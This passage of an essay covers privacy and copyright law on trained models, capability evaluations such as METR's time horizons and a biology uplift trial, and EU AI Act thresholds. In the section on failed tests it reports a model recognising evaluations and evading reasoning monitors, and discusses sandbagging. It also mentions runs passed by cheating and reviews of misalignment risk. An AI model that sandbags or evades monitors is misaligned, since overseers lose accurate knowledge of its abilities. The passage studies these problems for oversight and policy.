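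If the law treated a model as holding personal data, the GDPR's limit on storage would apply to the model. A company might then have to discard it, or make it gradually forget older data, once the data had served its purpose. A company that bought such a model might have to publish where it came from. People could ask for their data to be removed from it. Querying a model resembles consulting every training record at once, so one person using the right to object might be able to stop all use of the model, which Veale and colleagues thought was probably disproportionate.

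They did not recommend relying on any of this. They knew of no inversion attack outside research, and they called it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on what is essentially a security flaw. A model that profiles people unfairly may have no such flaw. If it does, the person who complains would have to prove it, often without the list that makes the attack possible. A developer could also escape the duties by repairing the flaw, while the model went on profiling people as before.

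### The European test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The Board adopted its answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), on 17 December. A few models clearly contain personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate her voice. The Board thinks that personal data may also remain "absorbed" in the weights of other models, even when the developer never meant the model to reveal them. National authorities must therefore decide case by case.

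A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any other information an attacker might have.

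A filter on a chatbot's answers helps prevent people from extracting personal data through queries, but it does not stop someone who has the weights. The Board also accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions about a model open to the public and one that only a company's employees can use. The same weights might therefore be anonymous while they stay on the company's servers and become personal data when the company publishes them.

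Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so averages are of little use to a developer. A medical model that had memorised almost nothing on average would still fail if it had memorised one patient's record as completely as Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *1984*.

The Board also eases the problem of proof that worried Veale and colleagues. It expects the developer to document its case with test results, estimates of the likelihood of re-identification and an analysis of the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters. If an authority cannot confirm from these documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle even if no one has extracted personal data from the model. Successful tests show only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. The developer of a large language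 model would find it hard to meet these expectations, and the Board says that authorities should by default expect to examine such claims thoroughly.

### After unlawful training

Ireland also asked what happens to a model if its developer had no lawful basis for the training. The Board answered with three scenarios.

In the first case, the model still holds personal data and the developer then runs it. The authority must judge how far the original breach affects the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the authority counts the unlawful training against the developer when weighing the interests at stake.

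In the second case, the model still holds personal data but a different company runs it. That company should have checked where the model came from, in particular whether a court or authority had already found an infringement or whether the data came from a security breach.

In the third scenario, which matters most for retained capabilities, a developer trains a model unlawfully and makes it anonymous, and then the developer or someone else uses it. If running the model really involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the earlier breach should not affect it. For example, a company might train a diagnostic model on hospital records it had no right to use, then remove everything that could identify a patient. It could then sell the model's diagnostic skill, which came from those records, and would have no further GDPR duties for the model's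 operation.

The Board qualifies this in two ways. A company does not get the exemption merely by claiming that its model is anonymous. Authorities also keep their powers over the original training, which range from a fine to an order to erase the dataset or, where proportionate, the model. But these powers address breaches, and a developer that trained lawfully and then made its model anonymous has committed none at either stage.

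Differential privacy, the main technique for making models anonymous, is designed to leave their skills intact. It adds a measured amount of random noise during training, so that the model is almost the same whether or not any one person's record was included. This hides what is particular to each patient and keeps what patients have in common, which is what a diagnostic model needs. Veale and colleagues note that such methods can in theory learn as much as ordinary ones, but found that in practice they are expensive, easily undermined by small software errors and poor at protecting unusual people. In a dataset on wealth that included Bill Gates, for example, the noise needed to hide him would make the results absurd.

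### Hamburg and California

Five months before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper arguing that large language models contain no personal data. The commissioner reasoned that training breaks text into tokens, which may split a name into several fragments, and that the weights record only mathematical relationships between those tokens. On this view, merely storing a language model is not processing personal data, and a breach of the GDPR during training does not make later use of the model unlawful. People would be able to demand access, correction or erasure for what they type into a chatbot and for what it answers, but not for the model itself.

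Hamburg's argument from fragments is weak, because any computer file breaks text into small units that mean nothing alone. What matters is whether someone can get them back in the right order, as Cooper and colleagues did with a whole Harry Potter novel. Hamburg also argues that attacks on models take so much effort that nobody is reasonably likely to use them. This argument is better, but it depends on the evidence about each model. It may well hold for a person mentioned once on an obscure web page and fail for someone whose details appear on thousands of pages. The Board left that question to be decided model by model. If a model proves to be anonymous, Hamburg and the Board agree that unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful.

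California's legislature took nearly the opposite view from Hamburg. Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008) amended the state's main privacy law, effective January 2025. Under the amended law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", which include compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The clause depends on what a system can output, so it is unclear whether it covers a system whose filters reliably block personal information that remains in the weights.

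The rights attached to this broad definition are fairly narrow. Californians can require a business to delete personal information that it collected from them, which does not obviously include information a developer gathered about them elsewhere. The law also excludes most publicly available information, and developers take much of their training data from public web pages. A customer whose private conversations with a chatbot were used to train its next version has the strongest claim.

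### What an erasure request can achieve

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date in the model, and that it could block answers containing the date only by blocking everything else about the person as well.

On Hamburg's view, such a person can complain only about the chatbot's answers, so reliably blocking those answers would resolve her complaint. The Board's view may entitle her to have her data erased from the weights, if the weights contain it and someone could extract it. On that view, an authority can also order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if she hasn't asked.

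That order would be hard to carry out. Retraining without her data takes time, energy and money, and machine unlearning was rarely possible when Veale and colleagues wrote in 2018. They pointed out that when Google honours Europe's "right to be forgotten", it appears to filter links out between its trained search model and the page of results, rather than remove them from the model.

Even perfect erasure would seldom change what a model can do, because one person's record has little influence on its skills. Veale and colleagues thought the right to erasure would become more useful if many people exercised it together, perhaps through something like an online petition. That could work against a small model trained on data from members of one patients' association, but it is hard to imagine it working against a model trained on much of the internet.

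The Digital Omnibus has not yet changed any of this, because the part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. A model could satisfy the clause EU governments agreed in October 2026 on incidental sensitive data and still fail the Board's anonymity test, which also counts what the developer could extract.

The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, also reworded the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation had such means. A model might then be personal data for its developer but not for a customer who could only send it queries. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the change.

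### London: a model that no longer contains the pictures

Copyright owners ask whether a model is a copy of their work. As Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed out, this question arises for much the same reason as in privacy law, which is that models can reproduce some of their training material on request even though they do not store texts and images as a hard drive does.

Getty Images' case against Stability AI originally included a claim about training. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette* that Getty withdrew this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's pictures would infringe copyright there. According to Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty still argued that Stability's import and distribution of Stable Diffusion in the country was secondary infringement,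 which means dealing in an unlawful copy that someone else may have made.

On the facts, the judge found that exposure to Getty's works had altered the weights during training, but that the weights never stored the visual information in those works. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) says she found that the model had learned patterns and features. As explained above, Getty had not claimed that the weights stored the visual information.

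On the law, she agreed with Getty that an imported "article" can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that an infringing copy must still be a copy. Getty had argued that it was enough for copying to happen while the model was being made. She rejected this, and Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* quotes her reasoning that a model does not become an infringing copy just because its weights were exposed to infringing copies during training.

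Getty partly succeeded over the model's outputs. Some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images with Getty's watermark, which in limited circumstances infringed its trade marks. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible for this, rather than the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data.

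The judge who gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright said that the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it has never contained a copy. If the court accepts this, whether a model is an infringing copy under English law would depend on how its developer made it, and nobody would need to extract a picture from it to prove infringement.

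Even then Getty might gain little. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability imports weights into the UK only when people download them. For the web version, the weights stay on servers abroad, and British users receive only the pictures. A developer could probably avoid liability by withdrawing the downloadable version.

### Munich: lyrics fixed in probabilities

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court decided GEMA's case against OpenAI. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

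The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's replies to simple prompts. It found as a fact that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the texts were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It then held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters in a form from which they could be reproduced, and that this was legally a copy. EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court thought it irrelevant that the form here was a set of probabilities. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has appealed.

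The Munich court also held that the EU exception for text and data mining covers extracting information from texts but not a model that keeps the texts themselves. This distinction is close to the one between retained content and retained capability. A developer whose model keeps the lyrics of a song needs permission, but how German songs rhyme is the kind of information that the exception allows developers to extract.

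In its other Munich case, against the music generator Suno, GEMA relied on the same kind of evidence. It prompted Suno and compared the output with songs such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool".

### Luxembourg: articles that may never have been in the training data

The EU's Court of Justice could settle for the whole Union whether a model is a copy, but it may not get the chance in its first case on generative AI. A publisher of Hungarian news sites, Like Company, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, alleging that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the chatbot had repeatedly reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

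An Advocate General advises the Court before it rules, but the advice is not binding. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) recommends that the Court decline to answer the questions on training. Szpunar sees no support for the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and says training is in any case not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. He still discusses training in case his views help the Court, but warns that some of them are provisional. He thinks that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction, and that allowing it under the exception for data mining would not unreasonably prejudice the owners.

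The Advocate General's advice on Gemini's answers is less favourable to Google. The chatbot can search the web while it answers a question and base its reply on the articles it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his conclusion that this can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) called the opinion a setback for the company. But this kind of infringement happens when someone asks a question, so Google could stop it by disconnecting the chatbot from the publishers' sites, without changing the model's weights.

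### Does the evidence explain the split?

What each claimant proved explains most of the difference between the results. GEMA showed the Munich court that the same lyrics appeared in the training data and in the model's answers. Getty did not try to show the London court that the model contained any of its photographs, and Like Company could not show that its articles had been used in training.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to adopt a rule that would fit this pattern. They predict that judges will take a functional approach and find a copy of a work in a model only where the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Whether a model contains a copy could matter in more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and neither the statute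 nor earlier cases give much help with the question. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the leading cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The prediction does not obviously favour developers, since it would make some widely used models unlawful copies of some books.

Treating a model as a copy of any book that can be straightforwardly extracted from it would have strange effects. The same file of weights would be a copy of *1984* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The answer would also depend on the effort put into extraction, since longer prompts drew far more of *Beloved* out of Llama 3.1 70B. A court would have to decide how long a prompt can be before extraction stops being straightforward.

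Some legal disagreement remains between the London and Munich courts. The London judge distinguished learned patterns from stored visual information, while the Munich court thought the form of storage irrelevant if the text could be extracted. An English court would have to choose between these views if a claimant made Stable Diffusion produce a near-exact copy of one of its training photographs. Such a claim is realistic, because the experts in Getty's case agreed that the model can do this for some images. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* adds that the judge had the court's order state that she had not ruled on the training claim, so that argument also remains open.

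### A model that passes every test

Suppose the developer of the published-papers model tries to satisfy all these authorities. It respects publishers' opt-outs, removes duplicate papers and leaves out the case reports. It hires testers, who fail to extract any passage or patient's details. The Board would have no reason to treat the weights as personal data, and AB 1008 would not apply to a system that cannot output personal information. The Munich court would find no text fixed in the parameters. Even Getty's argument on appeal would not apply to the model, because it requires that making the model would have infringed copyright. Yet the model could plan experiments as well as before, except for anything it might have learned from the case reports.

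Szpunar writes near the start of his opinion that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI, and the same is true of data protection law. Both can require a developer to remove a song or a patient's record from a model. But memorisation is often a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted its training data too closely, and Veale and colleagues note that the GDPR's duty of data protection by design might oblige developers to avoid it. A developer that avoids overfitting will tend to get a model that memorises fewer of the papers it was trained on and is better at chemistry that was not in its training data.

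## Can an overseer find out what a model is able to do?

An overseer can't learn how well the published-papers model plans experiments by testing what it has memorised. That requires a capability evaluation, in which someone gives the model tasks and sees how well it does them. Some laws now require these evaluations, but their value depends on how much an overseer can learn from the results.

### Working back from a harm

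Testers usually start with a harm and work backwards. Suppose they fear that the Dublin company's model could help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. They ask what such a person lacks and which abilities in a model would make up for it, such as choosing materials or working out why a dish of cells has died. They then write tasks that require those abilities and can be marked, usually with a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one.

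The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance rather than its first answer. They switch off any filters that make the model refuse. They also give the same tasks to people, since a score of 60% indicates more ability if specialists score 40% than if they score 90%. Ideally, they have already set a threshold, a result at which the developer must add safeguards, hold the model back or at least test further.

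This chain has two weak links. The tasks stand in for an ability, and the ability stands in for a harm.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter.

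In early 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it relies on an estimate, usually an expert's.

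METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. For elicitation, the staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. After that, the model attempts each of the remaining tasks several times. The staff look for runs that it passed by cheating, and check whether it had a large enough token budget to finish.

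In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula that turns these passes and failures into a time horizon:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

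The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, so it would fail one time in five at tasks that take a person that long. Someone who wants to rely on the model's work should look at the 80% horizon, but someone worried about misuse should look at the horizon for a success rate of 50% or lower, because a criminal who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

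In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report results on new and harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best models of March 2025. The researchers estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

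Models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement, though Kinniment and colleagues found improvement there too. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

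### How far to trust one model's figure

The figure of "27 hours" is less precise than it looks. In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The model had passed so many of the tasks that few remained to show where its ability ended. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, which had few long ones. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take (METR, 2026).

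The choice of curve also matters. In its March note, METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This would have been a better performance, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Excluding tasks that were publicly available online cut the estimate to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

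The same increase in a model's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

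Errors in the human times affect the trend across models less than they affect the horizons of particular models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons of particular models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for an overseer, who has to decide about one particular model. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the reanalysis does not rule out and that could affect even the trend.

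### A high score and a person in a laboratory

A time horizon describes what a model does without human help on METR's clear, self-contained tasks. The harm in the virus example depends instead on what a person can do with a model but not without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of that question in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

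The study's 153 participants were recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous answers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

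The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. In these, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

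Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five people without them (6.6%). The difference is not meaningful, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

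The partial results slightly favour the models. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore shows that a very large benefit to beginners was unlikely, but not that the models were useless.

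Models of the same period did better than experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners cannot tell when an answer is wrong and do not know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Two in five participants never uploaded a photo for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle a pipette better than text does.

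The result applies to beginners using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst case. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later pilot with different people and different work, found a clear effect. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight. The pilot covered a single task, and because it had no group without AI, it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the full benefit of using AI.

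Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with time horizons inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' data cover different work from METR's tasks, so dividing a time horizon by 33 does not give a reliable estimate of the true one. But METR has also found that scores on its tasks drop substantially when a person, rather than a program, judges the work as a whole.

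For the Dublin company's model, a high score on written chemistry questions would therefore be a reason to run a laboratory trial but would not measure the danger. But such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released better models.

### Why a failed test proves little

If a model passes a well-made test without cheating, it has the ability being tested, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have missed it. A test therefore shows the least that a model can do on tasks of that kind, and its true ability may be higher.

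The most familiar reason a test misses a capability is weak elicitation. Short prompts, for example, recovered very little of *Beloved*. METR's evaluations typically take a week or two, while someone who wants to misuse a model may have months and can learn from everyone else who has tried. Tests of whether machine unlearning has worked can fail for the same reason.

Testers can also find only the capabilities they test for. METR's tasks contain no chemistry, so they would reveal almost nothing about the published-papers model. Testers also can't safely assume that a new model resembles the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of METR's machine-learning research tasks, but Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, succeeded every time.

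Tools added after testing can make up for a weakness that testers correctly recorded. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles for the AI group. The researchers note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. Connecting one of these systems to a mid-2025 model from the trial would give a user a more useful assistant than the participants had, without changing the model's weights.

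The hardest problem arises when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's safety, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Recognising a test is not evidence of sandbagging, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from a model that cannot tell tests from ordinary use.

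In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It acknowledges, among other limitations of this argument, that the models may have more such capabilities than it believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### What an auditor can conclude from queries, weights and records

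An outside auditor may have much less access to a model than its developer has. If he can only query the model, he can prove that it is able to do something by getting it to do it, but he cannot easily prove that it is unable to. A refusal may come from a filter rather than a lack of skill, and he may not be able to tell whether the company has changed the model since he last tested it. He also has to keep his questions from leaking into the training data of later models. METR, for example, tests open-weight models only through providers that agree to retain none of its data.

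An auditor who has a model's weights can keep an exact copy and repeat a test on it years later. The auditor can also train away refusals and look for skills that prompting alone does not reveal. The book researchers used open-weight models, so they could calculate the probability that a model would reproduce a passage instead of waiting for it to do so. But weights do not show how a model acquired a skill. METR had to ask Anthropic whether Opus 4.6 had been trained on METR's public tasks, and would have had to ask even if it had the weights.

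A developer's internal records could help an auditor find out what a model is able to do. They may include training logs, the developer's own test results, reports of misbehaviour, and figures on how much work the model does for the developer's staff. From these, an auditor can find out whether the developer tried hard to elicit an ability and whether it has published its more worrying results. The auditor can also check a safeguard by reading the cases it missed. Records cannot reveal an ability that the developer never looked for, so auditors still need to run their own tests.

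### The same risk report with less and with more access

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different access, which gives a rare chance to see how access affects a review. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed only wording and some points of method in response to the company's comments.

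Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of safeguards or training. Their agreement therefore depends on capability tests and is subject to the weaknesses of those tests. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

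The internal version of the report contained examples that the public version left out. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that a reader of the public report could not have reached. However, the reviewers had only Anthropic's account of its evidence.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic had announced broader access for the future. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it has begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team's six members have company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their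 risk analysis.

The November review covered the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself, and METR could draw on extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had stated that the speed-up in research was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put it just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

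The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a broader study of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for it. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. It also described the missing evidence in general terms, but readers cannot check the conclusions against that evidence.

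Such arrangements also depend on each company's consent, so the Dublin company could decline. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that looked at AI agents inside the four developers that took part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### When imperfect tests are good enough

Testing is still useful despite these limitations. Engineers often work with imperfect measurements, and they allow for errors by repeating tests and leaving a margin. An overseer could do the same by acting well before a model's score reaches a dangerous level and by testing again whenever something changes. Even a rough test can distinguish a model that struggles with ten-minute tasks from one that completes day-long ones.

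How long a safety margin lasts depends on the size of the measurement error and the speed of progress. Suppose an overseer considers a model dangerous once its time horizon is three times today's best. If the measured figure could be too low by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the remaining margin is a factor of 1.3. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, new models would exceed that margin in about six weeks. An annual inspection would then be useless, but testing each new model before release might be adequate. A model already on sale improves only when someone gives it better tools or trains it further, so for the Dublin company, retesting after each such change would make more sense than testing at fixed intervals.

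Repeating a test helps only with errors that vary from one test to the next. If the testers use the same poor prompts every time, they will get the same underestimate every time, and a model that sandbags could do so at each inspection. Using several teams with different methods, some with access to the weights, protects against these errors better than frequent tests by one team.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone yet knows enough to set such a margin for the risk that people lose control of AI. In Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, that training may have taught models to do well on the tests, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the danger even a few months ahead. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that such methods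 can develop, and thinks it is premature to talk about auditing compliance until those methods exist.

Her objection is weaker for a narrow skill with a measurable effect. Hong and colleagues put an upper limit of about 2.6 on the average benefit to beginners, and an overseer could repeat their trial with the published-papers model and use the result to choose a margin. That works as long as the testers know roughly how wrong they may be, can test faster than the ability grows, and can still act on what they find. While the Dublin company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw the model after a bad result in the third year. If it published the weights in the first year, it could not do the same to copies that others had already made.

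## Which laws already apply to a model's capabilities?

The Dublin company can withdraw its model trained on published papers after a bad test result, but whether any law requires the test depends mostly on the model's size. The EU, California and New York start with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which they treat as a rough sign of what it may be able to do. The US federal government relies on secret tests of hacking skill. China's main rules for generative AI apply when the public can use the service. None of these triggers depends on how the developer obtained its data.

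### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office, considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

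A general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. For a language model, developers usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, from which researchers extracted a whole Harry Potter novel, has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little short of the threshold. If the published-papers model also had 70 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens of scientific papers, each seen once, its training would take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. That is enough for the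 Commission to treat it as general-purpose, but about 60 times too small for the presumption of systemic risk.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold (WilmerHale, 2025). The developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of weights, the size or quality of the dataset, the results of capability tests and the model's reach in the EU market (WilmerHale, 2025).

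A company whose model is above the threshold must therefore persuade the Commission that the model is not a systemic risk. For a model below the threshold, the Commission must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That would be difficult with the published-papers model, which might match the best models at planning experiments but be mediocre at everything else. The Act's general duties would require the Dublin company to document how it trained and tested the model, but not to test it for dangerous skills.

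### Duties that continue after release

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for the developer of a model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that run it from attack.

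A code of practice from July 2025 makes these duties more specific. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. They give the AI Office a report on each model when they release it. For their most capable models, they update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

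Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and continue through all later development, deployment and use. A company that sold a model of this class for five years would have duties for all five, even if it had deleted every training document in the first year. This is the clearest exception to the rule that most legal duties stop applying once the training data are deleted.

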